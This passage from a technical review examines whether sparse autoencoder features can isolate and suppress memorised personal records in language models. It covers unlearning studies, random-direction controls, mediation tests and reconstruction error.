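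The researchers learned these directions from model-generated text that mixed real details from the training data with invented ones. Varying the proportion of real details had no consistent effect on the results. In one set of tests, the best direction came from text in which only 25% of the details were real. They conclude that the directions reflect features common to memorised and unmemorised details. On this evidence, the directions seem to reflect a tendency to write personal details more than a place where the model stores them.

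Subtracting the directions is a partial defence. Marchyok and colleagues tested it on a 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model fine-tuned on emails. They generated 200,000 texts without a specific prompt and counted the distinct personal details from the training data that appeared in them. For the version trained on Enron emails, subtraction reduced the number of email addresses from 2,428 to 2,174 and personal names from 21,651 to 18,089, without an obvious loss of text quality. Under a stronger extraction method, subtraction removed almost all the Enron details but also ruined the quality of the text.

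The model therefore still wrote about 90% of the email addresses in the gentler test. This suggests that the direction changes how often the model starts to write an address, while other parts of the activations determine which address it writes. If the direction held the addresses themselves, subtracting it should have removed far more of them.

PrivacyScalpel and the study by Marchyok and colleagues both found something common to a type of data. In PrivacyScalpel, Frikha and colleagues chose features for their strength across many people's addresses and tested them on other people's addresses. Marchyok and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a study of features specific to individual records, and contrast those features with their own shared directions.

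### Features for known and unknown people

Some features separate people by whether the model has learned about them. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found SAE features that fire mainly on names a model has learned something about, and others that fire mainly on unfamiliar names. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) used this finding to make models unlearn information about particular people.

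They gave the model a set of well-known names and a set of invented ones, and recorded which features fired on the last token of each name. For feature $j$, the recognition score is

$$s_j = r_j^{\text{known}} - r_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $r_j$ is the share of names in that set on which the feature fired. A feature that fires on 70% of the known names and 10% of the unknown ones scores 0.6. Yamashita and colleagues counted a feature as a known-entity feature if it scored above 0.4 and as an unknown-entity feature if it scored below −0.4.

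To make the model forget someone, they adjusted its weights until that person's name looked unfamiliar. Their training loss at each layer is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{known}} \max(u_j + c,\, 0) + \sum_{j \in \text{unknown}} \max(-u_j + c,\, 0)$$

where $u_j$ is the encoder's value for feature $j$ before it removes negative numbers, and $c$ is 1. A known-entity feature with a value of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and adds nothing once its value falls to −1. Unknown-entity features have to rise above 1. The loss therefore stops pushing when the name looks unknown, unlike methods that keep making the correct answers less likely and can eventually damage the whole model.

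The researchers tried this on 100 real people from a benchmark of well-known figures such as Stephen King. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions about these people fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, while its accuracy on questions about other subjects fell only from 83.9% to 83.5%. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on questions about the 100 people fell from 80.1% to 57.1%. The alternative methods reduced this accuracy less when the researchers stopped them at a similar limit on collateral damage.

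They also looked for traces of the target inside Llama. They took the activation on the last token of the name, found the 50 tokens it most strongly favoured, and counted how many were connected with the person. Their method substantially reduced this number in the middle and later layers, whereas training the model against the correct answers hardly changed it. This is better evidence of internal change than a change in the recognition features, which the method was designed to alter.

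The method can target individuals, but its features are not specific to them. The same known-entity features fire on many people, and the training affects one person mainly because it uses only that person's name. The SAE shows how the model represents an unfamiliar name, but not where it stores Stephen King's birthplace. After training, the model still answered almost half the questions about the targeted people.

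Private individuals would be a harder case. A model might represent "Jane Roe" as an unfamiliar name and still complete her phone number when given the text that preceded it in the training data, so making her name look even less familiar might have little effect. Yamashita and colleagues did not test this. Their method also removes knowledge about a person as a whole, which may be more than a deletion request covers.

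### Suppressing one invented author at a time

The TOFU benchmark (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) makes it easier to compare individuals. It consists of profiles of made-up authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. The other authors are good comparisons because their profiles have the same format and contain the same kinds of facts.

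Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, used TOFU to test whether larger dictionaries separate authors better. They trained three GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B on the benchmark, then trained dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 features on every layer. For each author, they ranked features by average strength on text to be forgotten minus average strength on text about retained authors. They suppressed the top 50, 100, 200 or 500, reducing the highest-ranked feature to about 2% of its strength and the others by less.

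To measure the effect, they divided the increase in the model's prediction error on the text to be forgotten by the increase on the text to be retained. A selectivity of 1 means equal damage to both. The averages over all layers were:

| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
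| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries gave much better selectivity in the two largest models and slightly worse selectivity in the smallest. This lends some support to the idea that a small dictionary merges people whom a larger one can separate. But selectivity is a ratio, so it can improve even as the damage to the model's predictions about retained authors grows. Hatua and colleagues also report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. With the largest dictionary for Llama, perplexity rose by about 133 on the text to be forgotten and by 24 on the retained authors, compared with 8 and 3 with the smallest dictionary.

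Many features still responded to both groups. Hatua and colleagues took the 2,048 features most specific to the text to be forgotten and divided the number active on both groups by the number active on either. With the largest dictionary, the result was 0.47 for GPT-2 Large and 0.74 for Llama. In GPT-2 Small it was almost 1. These figures may exaggerate the overlap, because a feature counted as active even if its average strength was tiny. Even so, most of the selected features in Llama responded to other authors too, although the selection was supposed to favour features that distinguish an author from the rest.

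Two details of the experiment make it hard to treat these as features for individual authors. The researchers trained the dictionaries only on text about the retained authors, so no feature could have formed in response to an author absent from that text. The dictionaries had to represent the missing authors with features learned from the others. The paper also leaves it somewhat unclear what the ranking compared. It describes the ranking as separate for each author, but the formula for the forget-set average doesn't specify whether the set contains one author's questions or those of all the authors to be forgotten.

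The choice of training text for the SAE could also raise selectivity by itself. The intervention replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and an SAE trained on the retained authors should reconstruct text about them more accurately. The model would then do worse on the other authors even with no features suppressed. A larger dictionary might fit the retained text more closely and widen this gap. Hatua and colleagues compare the suppressed model with the original model, so their selectivity scores don't separate the effects of suppression and reconstruction. They also report no comparison with features chosen at random.

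TOFU authors are easier to locate than most real people. Each author has 20 question-and-answer pairs. Hatua and colleagues went through the training data 10 times for Llama and 15 times for the GPT-2 models, so Llama processed 200 pairs about each author, counting repeats, and the GPT-2 models processed 300. A feature could respond to the author's name in all of them, but a particular fact, such as a birthplace, might appear in only one or two of the 20 pairs. Even a feature that identified an author perfectly would therefore be broader than a record-level feature.

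### Training a dictionary to tell people apart

An ordinary SAE trained on text about the authors to be forgotten still separates them poorly from the other authors. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) trained SAEs on Wikipedia text and on TOFU text about both groups. They used three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and paraphrased the passages about each author to be forgotten in many ways.

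For each feature $q$ and author $a$, they calculated

$$s_q(a) = \frac{\text{average strength on text about } a}{\text{average strength on background text}}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that responded only to one author would have a very high score. In the Qwen model, the five best features for each author averaged about 1.9 with an ordinary SAE, so they were less than twice as strong on the author as on everything else. The whole pattern of features was no more similar between two tokens about the same author than between a token about that author and a token of background text.

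Frequency can't easily explain this failure. About 13,000 of the 77,000 passages about authors concerned the people to be forgotten, so each of them appeared far more often than the frequency rule requires for a dictionary of a few thousand features. Zehavi and colleagues blame the amount of an activation that is specific to an author. If an activation is a sum of unrelated components, the reconstruction loss is

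$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j(1-C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the average squared size of component $j$ and $C_j$ is the share of it that the dictionary captures. Suppose a component common to all the authors has a size of 300 and one specific to Jane Roe has a size of 1. Capturing an extra 1% of the common component reduces the loss by 3, while capturing everything specific to Jane Roe reduces it by only 1.

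Measurements on Qwen also support the earlier calculation that a dictionary gains little from learning a feature for a record if shared features already rebuild most of the activation. The researchers found the three directions in which background activations varied most, then removed them from the activations on the target authors. The three largest directions of variation that remained were together about 329 times smaller than the three removed. Some drop is inevitable when the largest directions are removed first, but the researchers report a far bigger gap than with a random split of the same data.

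To solve this, they train the SAE using information about which passages belong together. They add a term to the loss that rewards similar features for passages about the same target author and different features for background text. In the most successful version, one part of the dictionary represents what the passages have in common and another what distinguishes the targets. The average score of the five best features rose from 1.9 to 24.5.

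Suppressing these features also worked much better than suppressing those from ordinary SAEs. Zehavi and colleagues scored each method by subtracting the probability of correct answers about the forgotten authors from the average probability of correct answers about others. In the search for the best settings, ordinary SAEs reached 0.07 on Qwen, 0.09 on Llama and 0.31 on Gemma. The SAEs with the extra training term scored 0.52 to 0.53 on all three, about the same as methods that change the model's weights.

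This is the best evidence so far that a sparse dictionary can contain features for particular people, but the researchers had to identify those people in advance. As with any dictionary trained on chosen text, the features may reflect what the passages repeat rather than what the model has memorised. The same check with invented people, whom the model never saw, would help distinguish the two.

Several authors the model was meant to forget shared the same features, and Zehavi and colleagues acknowledge that removing a shared feature for one author could affect another. The training term doesn't prevent this, because it contrasts each author with background text, not with the other authors. To test specificity, researchers would need to suppress one author's features and measure how much information the model can still produce about the others.

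Researchers can find a direction associated with a person without a dictionary. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, average a model's activations on prompts about one person and subtract the average on other prompts, most of them about other people. They suppress the resulting direction, then train the model to behave the same way without the suppression. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which indirect or reworded questions recovered information about the person fell from 63.9% to 20.2%.

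A direction found by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for another could be enough for a company that wants to remove what a model knows about a named person. But it is weak evidence that the model stores the person's details there, because two sets of prompts will almost always have different averages. The same subtraction would produce a direction for an invented person who has no phone number for the model to memorise.

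## Does suppressing a feature show that it caused the leak?

Suppressing a feature does not show that it caused the leak. If a model leaks fewer records afterwards, the feature may have carried those records, or suppressing it may have disrupted the model. A large enough change to a model's activations, in any direction, tends to make a confident answer less likely. Lee and colleagues tested for this with random-direction controls on 36 combinations of model, layer and data type. Suppressing a single feature appeared to work in 17 of them by the usual measure, but only one passed stricter tests. Even that case is weak evidence that the method located a memorised record, because the people in the test did not appear in the text used to fine-tune the models.

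### Why a large push suppresses a confident answer

When a model already assigns a token a high probability, a random change to its activation can lower that probability much more than raise it. Suppose a model is completing "The email address of Jane Roe is" and choosing between two tokens, the correct start of her address and one alternative. It computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token's score is 4 higher, its probability is 98.2%. A random change that increases this lead by 6 raises the probability to almost 100%, a gain of less than two percentage points. One that reduces the lead by 6 lowers the probability to 11.9%.

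The same asymmetry holds with any number of tokens. Researchers usually measure it with the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability, which is zero for a certain outcome and more negative for less likely ones. If the score of each token $v$ is $w_v\cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's final activation, the log-probability of token $y$ is

$$\log p_y(h) = w_y\cdot h - \log\sum_v e^{\,w_v\cdot h}$$

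This function never curves upwards, so for any push $\delta$ and its opposite

$$\frac{\log p_y(h+\delta)+\log p_y(h-\delta)}{2} \le \log p_y(h)$$

In the two-token example, the log-probability starts at −0.02 and averages −1.06 after the two pushes. The inequality is exact only for the final activation, and it does not account for the rescaling that most models apply before computing scores. A push at an earlier layer passes through more computation and can occasionally raise the log-probability on average, so researchers have to measure the effect of random pushes at each layer.

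A general loss of accuracy can look like the removal of a record even when researchers count leaked addresses instead of measuring probabilities, because small losses on each token multiply across an address. If suppressing a feature disrupts the model enough to lower the probability of each token from 95% to 75%, the chance of producing a ten-token address falls from about 60% to about 6%.

### Single features compared with random directions

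Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on invented clinical notes, each of which ended with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They trained a TopK dictionary at three layers of each model, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The dictionaries had roughly 29,000 to 33,000 features, with 32 active on each token. They trained the dictionaries on a separate set of 50,000 invented notes about people who did not appear in the test.

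The researchers tested 36 cases, one for each combination of three models, three layers and four types of data. In each case, they found features that fired strongly near the personal detail and tried suppressing each one on ten people's records. They kept the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct detail, then tested it on 50 other people's records. The test used nine prompt formats, including a Korean label and a sentence of ordinary prose.

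To suppress a feature with direction $d$ and strength $z_t$ on token $t$, they changed the activation $h_t$ to

$$h'_t = h_t - 2\,z_t\,d$$

Subtracting $z_t d$ once would remove the feature's contribution, so subtracting it twice reverses the contribution. Nothing changes on tokens where the feature is inactive. The random-direction control makes a change of the same size on the same tokens:

$$h'_t = h_t - 2\,\lVert z_t d\rVert\, r$$

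Here $r$ is a random unit vector that, like the feature's direction, stays fixed throughout a run. The researchers averaged the results over three random draws of $r$.

They also added a measure based on rank, because a model can assign a lower probability to the correct token and still prefer it to every other. If the probability falls from 99% to 60%, greedy decoding produces the same output as before. The rank cost of a detail is

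$$b = \sum_t \log_2(\text{rank}_t)$$

A token the model ranks first adds 0, one it ranks second adds 1, and one it ranks eighth adds 3. A higher total means an attacker would have to try more candidates.

For a case to pass, the average log-probability per token had to fall by at least 0.3, which lowers a typical token's probability by about a quarter, and the rank cost had to rise by at least 1. Both changes also had to be at least five times as large as the effects of the random directions.

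### One case in 36

Seventeen cases (47%) counted as successes by log-probability alone. Only one, the feature chosen for names in Llama's middle layer, met all four criteria. Three cases would have passed if effects had needed to be only twice as large as the random ones.

For four of the name cases, the researchers added a harder comparison. They replaced the chosen feature's direction with those of 20 other features from the same dictionary, keeping the size of the change the same. The changes in log-probability were:

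| Case (names) | Chosen feature | Random directions | Other features, average | Other features with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, middle layer | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, middle layer | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, early layer | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, middle layer | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

In Gemma's middle layer, random directions suppressed all four types of data more than the chosen feature did. For email addresses, the average reduction was 3.58 with random directions and 0.31 with the feature. For names, random directions had the larger effect for all 50 people. An engineer who tested only the chosen feature would have seen a large drop in the probability of the correct name and concluded that the feature was important.

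In three of the nine dictionaries, the search failed in a different way, choosing the same feature for all four types of data. In Llama's early layer, this shared feature fired about equally strongly near names, IDs, phone numbers and email addresses, but reversing it lowered the log-probability of names by 4.57 and of the other types by about 1.96 on average. In Qwen's early layer, reversing the shared feature made names less likely and email addresses more likely. How strongly a feature fires on a type of data therefore poorly predicts the effect of suppressing it. Some of the imbalance may come from the data, since random directions in Gemma's middle layer also disturbed names far more than the other types.

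Suppression could also damage the model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues checked three of the name cases on 200 questions from each of three tests, two medical and one general. In Qwen's middle layer, accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 57% to 23.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. In Gemma's middle layer, it fell from 60.5% to 34.5%. Across the three tests, these two cases lost between 12 and 34 points. Llama's passing case lost no accuracy on any test, although it scored 31% on one before suppression, about what guessing among three answers would give.

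The strength of the intervention made little difference in the clearest cases. When the researchers subtracted up to five times the chosen feature's contribution, Llama's feature still had a far larger effect than random directions, and Gemma's still had a smaller effect than random directions. In Qwen's middle layer, the feature's modest advantage disappeared when they subtracted three times its contribution instead of twice.

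### Choosing a fair random direction

A random direction is nearly at right angles to the patterns that real activations follow. Lee and colleagues considered whether pushes in such directions are unusually disruptive, which would bias the control against the chosen features. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 suggest that they are usually less disruptive. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that, from layer 3 onwards, the model's output was more sensitive to changes along the difference between two real activations than to random changes, even when the random changes had the same overall spread as real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), the model also reacted more to pushes towards activations assembled from SAE features than to pushes towards randomly sampled points.

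These results are evidence that dictionaries find directions the model uses. They also make a purely random direction too weak a comparison. Suppressing a feature might make the model less likely to output Jane Roe's address than suppressing a random direction would, simply because the model uses that feature for something, even if only for punctuation. In Llama's early layer, for example, the chosen feature had more than twice the effect of random directions but a smaller effect than 14 of the 20 other features.

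The choice of baseline has changed conclusions before. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared the errors in SAE reconstructions with a more realistic set of random directions and found that the errors' effect on GPT-2's output no longer looked abnormal. Researchers had previously thought the effect was unusually strong for the size of the errors.

The size of an intervention doesn't always explain its effect, however. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests steering directions made by subtracting a model's activations on contrasting examples. Across 109 combinations of settings, the learned directions moved the model's behaviour the intended way by 0.124 on average, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Directions from examples with shuffled labels did no better than random ones. The learned directions also had a much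 larger effect than random directions matched to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

Those experiments tried to make a model behave in a particular way, which a random change is unlikely to do. Stopping a model from completing an address is easier, because general disruption is enough. The comparison matched by disruption would therefore be especially useful in privacy experiments, because it would show whether suppressing a feature blocks an address more effectively than another change that does equal damage elsewhere.

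### The causal mediation test

The main experiment is partly circular because the researchers used log-probability both to choose features and to judge them. They therefore ran a second experiment based on causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through one component of a system.

For each case, they built 50 pairs of texts that were identical up to the personal detail. One text, $x_1$, contained the original detail, and the other, $x_0$, contained a replacement of the same type. They defined the total effect as

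$$\text{TE} = \text{lp}(y\mid x_1) - \text{lp}(y\mid x_0)$$

where $\text{lp}(y\mid x)$ is the log-probability of the original detail $y$ given the text $x$. Read literally, the two terms would be equal, because the text before the detail is the same in both. Lee and colleagues interpret TE as the strength of the model's preference for the original detail over the replacement, which is the reading that makes sense of their results.

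The usual form of mediation analysis would copy an activation from one text into the other. At the token just before the detail, this would change nothing, since the activations there are identical. The researchers instead set a candidate feature $f$ to zero at that token and measured

$$\text{NIE}_f = \text{lp}(y\mid x_1, f=0) - \text{lp}(y\mid x_0)$$

NIE stands for natural indirect effect, but here it is the preference that remains without the feature. The share of the preference that passes through the feature is

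$$\text{MF}_f = 1 - \frac{\text{mean}(\text{NIE}_f)}{\text{mean}(\text{TE})}$$

For email addresses in Gemma, the average total effect was 2.580. Removing a candidate feature reduced it to 2.504 on average, so the typical candidate accounted for about 3% of the preference. A random change of the same size reduced it to 2.574.

The candidates in each case were the five features that fired most often at the token before the detail, where a feature has to fire to pass the firing test. With 36 cases, five features per case and 50 pairs of texts, this made 9,000 runs. None of the candidates had been chosen for the same case in the main experiment.

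The researchers set aside 30 features from combinations of model and data type that had almost no total effect. They classed 146 of the remaining 150 (97.3%) as indistinguishable from the random control. The other four all involved names in Gemma, where the candidates removed about a third of the preference on average and the random changes removed none.

The 97.3% figure depends on a loose definition of "indistinguishable", which covered any feature whose suppression left between half and twice as much of the preference as the random change did. For email addresses in Gemma, a feature had to remove about half of the preference to stand out, so one that accounted for 40% would still have counted as indistinguishable. Each run also made its change at only one token, although the model computes fresh activations for every later token of an address. It is therefore unlikely that any of these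 candidates controlled most of the recall at that token, but the test could have missed a feature with a smaller share.

### Was there a record to suppress?

The total effects were:

| Type of data | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | +0.609 | −0.283 | −0.604 |
| Patient ID | −0.413 | −0.233 | −0.025 |
| Phone number | −0.038 | +0.067 | −0.065 |
| Email address | +2.580 | +3.560 | +2.466 |

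Lee and colleagues used separate sets of people for fine-tuning the models, training the dictionaries and running the tests, and confirmed that no name, ID, phone number or email address appeared in more than one set. The models therefore could not have memorised the test addresses during fine-tuning. This suggests another explanation for the figures above, which Lee and colleagues interpret as clear memorisation of email addresses and little or no memorisation of phone numbers and patient IDs.

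The models could have guessed the email addresses from the patients' names. The researchers built each address from the patient's name, sometimes with a number, and one of seven common domains. If the text before the address includes the name, as it does in the fine-tuning format, a model can assign the right address a higher probability than others without having seen it before. It can't work out a phone number or an ID from a name. This explains why email addresses stand out in all three models. Luo and colleagues found the same kind of pattern completion behind many apparent leaks.

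The one case that passed all four criteria concerns names in Llama. The total effect there was negative, meaning that on average Llama assigned slightly higher probability to the replacement names than to the originals, so the mediation test provides no evidence that it had memorised the originals. The researchers chose the feature using ten people, and it was also effective across 50 others. It therefore behaves like a type-level feature, perhaps one that makes the model more likely to write a patient's name. The case does show that one direction can have a specific effect on a type of personal data without obvious damage, so the criteria are not impossibly strict.

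The researchers deliberately left the test people out of the dictionaries' training text so that the dictionaries would learn general patterns. The dictionaries therefore could not have learned record-level features for those people. The 35 failures are evidence about how well single type-level features suppress personal data, but they do not show whether a dictionary trained on text that included a memorised record could isolate it. To test that, researchers would have to fine-tune a model on known records, include those records in the dictionary's training text, and run the same interventions on a copy of the model not trained on them.

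Lee and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They changed one feature at a time, so they would have missed a record that depends on several features together. Their dictionaries had eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions. Larger dictionaries, which they did not try, might have separated the types of data that shared a feature. Their notes came from fixed templates and lacked the variety of real medical records. They ran no extraction attacks, so they don't know how often the models would have written out a detail in full.

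The selection is circular because a search for the largest drop in log-probability should favour the chosen feature in a later comparison based on log-probability, yet most of the chosen features still failed. The search also favours features whose removal is disruptive, whatever they represent. The candidates in the mediation test came from a different search and did no better, but this may be because features that fire most often before a phone number mainly represent the label "Phone" and the colon after it.

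None of this refutes PrivacyScalpel, in which Frikha and colleagues suppressed up to 2,000 features at once with little loss of general accuracy. But they had no control that changed the activations by the same amount, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice of features mattered.

### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

The doubts about suppression are part of a wider dispute over whether the standard tests of SAEs show that a dictionary has learned anything meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested dictionaries on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them. When their frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, the TopK dictionary recovered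 43%, and three other designs recovered only 7% to 9%.

The dictionaries recovered almost only the most common directions. They still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction did not show that they had found the rarer ones. A direction for one private person's record would probably be far rarer than any in this experiment.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while keeping part of each dictionary at or near its random starting values. In one version, the feature directions stayed fixed. In another, the encoder stayed fixed, so chance largely determined which text activated each feature. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a limited angle of where they started. On a test of how accurately written descriptions predicted when features fired, the restricted dictionaries scored up to 0.87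 and ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72.

The researchers' editing test comes closest to suppressing a personal record. It tries to change one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. However, the restricted dictionaries with that score had directions that could move by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. With completely fixed random directions, scores were between 0.57 and 0.62, so training did help.

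Those lower scores are still surprisingly high for random directions. The editing test learns which features to change, and a dictionary with more than 70,000 random directions gives it a huge number of combinations to choose from. An engineer who searched a large dictionary for features that block Jane Roe's address might also find a combination that works, even if the dictionary had learned nothing about her. Repeating the search with a random dictionary would show how much of the success came from the search.

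In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature fired. In many settings, these descriptions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones. When the researchers replaced the model's input with fresh noise at every token, accuracy fell almost to chance.

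A randomised model can still pass on patterns in its input. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The average description score mostly did not reflect this difference, so a feature that fires on Jane Roe's address and has an accurate description could come from a model that has memorised nothing.

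### How defenders of SAEs respond

Both groups of critics question the tests. Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are not a verdict against SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say SAEs may well find meaningful features in trained models. Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports this interpretation. It found that two measures in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, should not be used at all and that others were noisy. The random-baseline study took its concept and editing tests from SAEBench. If a test cannot reliably distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, similar scores are weak evidence that a trained dictionary is no better than a random one.

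Defenders also have some positive results. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that simple methods steered models better than SAE features did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the comparison used badly chosen features. They matched features to topic tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. These features steered Gemma 2 9B towards topics such as baseball almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning did, but less well than asking for the topic in the prompt.

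This defence applies mainly to common topics. Jørgensen and Hansen used only tags that occurred at least 50 times in their data, which they suspect helped by excluding topics too rare for the dictionary to have learned. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed systems. The blogger agarriga argues more broadly, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, that researchers who have given up on SAEs are overcorrecting.

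Side effects also appear to depend on which feature is steered, not only on how strongly. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models by the same amount. Some changed the output consistently and disturbed few other features, while others did not. Properties such as how similar a feature's direction was to those of other features predicted these differences better than how often or how strongly the feature fired. The predictions were weaker for Gemma 2 2B, and the most useful property varied between models.

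An engineer could use such predictions to discard disruptive features before trying to suppress a record. But Duan excluded features that almost never fired, so the predictions may not hold for record-level features.

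## What do dictionaries miss, and do other methods find it?

A dictionary leaves out part of every activation, and that part can contain evidence that a model was trained on a particular document. Nobody appears to have shown that it contains a personal record. Other methods also have difficulty isolating a single record. They reduce recitation or leakage across many texts, but the neurons, weights and connections they identify are shared by many records.

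### Evidence of training in the reconstruction error

Searching or suppressing a dictionary's features involves only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation $x$, not the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests whether $e$ contains evidence about a model's training. It trains separate detectors on $\hat{x}$ and $e$ to recognise documents used in fine-tuning. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detection from $\hat{x}$ was weaker than detection from the whole activation, and detectors trained on $e$ recovered much of the lost signal. Detection from $e$ was also better than from $\hat{x}$ in ten combinations of model and SAE from six architecture families. Differences in vector length, document length and vocabulary did not explain the pattern, nor did a test with shuffled labels.

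A small reconstruction error can contain most of the evidence because dictionary training gives little weight to the small components of an activation. This evidence matters for privacy even if the model never repeats the document. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on its patients' notes, evidence that Jane Roe's note was among them would reveal that she was a patient. But the detector only classifies documents the tester already has. It doesn't recover Roe's phone number from the error or show that the model uses the error to recall anything. Fine-tuning might leave a similar trace for every document, such as a sign that the text is familiar.

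Evidence of training can be hard to find in activations. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), classifiers trained on the activations of a model fine-tuned on mathematics scored between 0.30 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Scores were similar before fine-tuning. A test based on the probability the model assigned to each text did slightly better, at 0.61. The classifiers used only the 30 directions in which the activations varied most, so they may have discarded a small signal, as a dictionary would. The sample may also have been too small for this kind of test.

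The evidence may be in the error because fine-tuning adds directions that a dictionary trained on the original model doesn't have. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 instructions with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each text, the study subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and passed the difference through a published dictionary of 16,384 features. The dictionary's error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the difference itself, so an output of zero would have been more accurate. For new dictionaries trained on the differences, the error was 0.34 to 0.65 times as large.

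The directions in the new dictionaries also bore little resemblance to those in the published dictionary. On average, the closest match had a cosine similarity of about 0.07, roughly what random directions in a space of that size would give. However, the published dictionary was trained on whole activations, so some of its failure may come from being given the difference between two activations. A fairer test would reconstruct each activation separately and then subtract one reconstruction from the other.

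The subtraction could help find memorised records, although Prasanth K did not study them. It removes most of what the two models have in common, and Zehavi and colleagues say such shared components are why ordinary SAEs fail to separate people. A dictionary trained on the differences might therefore be more likely to learn a feature for a record in the fine-tuning data. The method needs a copy of the model from before it learned the record. Developers usually have one for fine-tuning data but not for data from the original training.

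### Errors at personal details

Good average reconstruction can hide large errors on names and phone numbers. Lee and colleagues measured the length of the error as a percentage of the length of the activation, first on the tokens of personal details and then, in brackets below, on all tokens:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% (5.2%) | 13.5% (6.8%) | 39.2% (10.5%) |
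| Qwen3 8B | 2.1% (5.9%) | 2.6% (8.6%) | 35.6% (11.3%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% (5.1%) | 6.4% (10.3%) | 8.8% (9.7%) |

All nine dictionaries reproduced over 98.8% of the variation in activations from notes they weren't trained on. In the early layers, they were more accurate on personal details than on other text, but in Llama's late layer, the error on personal details was almost four times the average.

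These errors can't consist of memorised records, because neither the models nor the dictionaries had been trained on data about the people in the test. The late layers may represent the exact characters of a name or number more closely, which could cause errors on strings the dictionaries weren't trained on. Gemma's late layer doesn't fit this explanation well, since its error on personal details was slightly below average. The figures do show that a late-layer dictionary can omit a lot of information at the tokens where a record would appear.

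PrivacyScalpel gives more direct evidence about recall because it used real addresses from the training data. Leakage dropped when Frikha and colleagues used reconstructions at layer 20, so the reconstruction error must have contained something that helped the model produce the addresses, although it could have been general information about the text.

When Lee and colleagues suppressed features, they edited the activation directly and left the error in place. If part of Jane Roe's number were in the error, their method could not remove that part by suppressing features, however well it chose them. Frikha and colleagues removed the error whenever they suppressed a feature, so some of the effect at a late layer could come from discarding the error.

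### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error is more complicated than a collection of unlearned features that a larger dictionary would eventually find. They predicted the error from the activation with a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix. This predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger dictionaries mostly made large errors on the same passages as smaller ones.

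The part of a dictionary's reconstruction error that a linear map can't predict, called nonlinear error, appears to contain fewer unlearned features. Dictionaries trained on it performed worse than dictionaries trained on the predictable part. Nonlinear error still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's performance when reconstructions replaced activations. A more careful search for the right feature strengths reduced it only very slightly. Predicting it from the features of earlier layers helped more.

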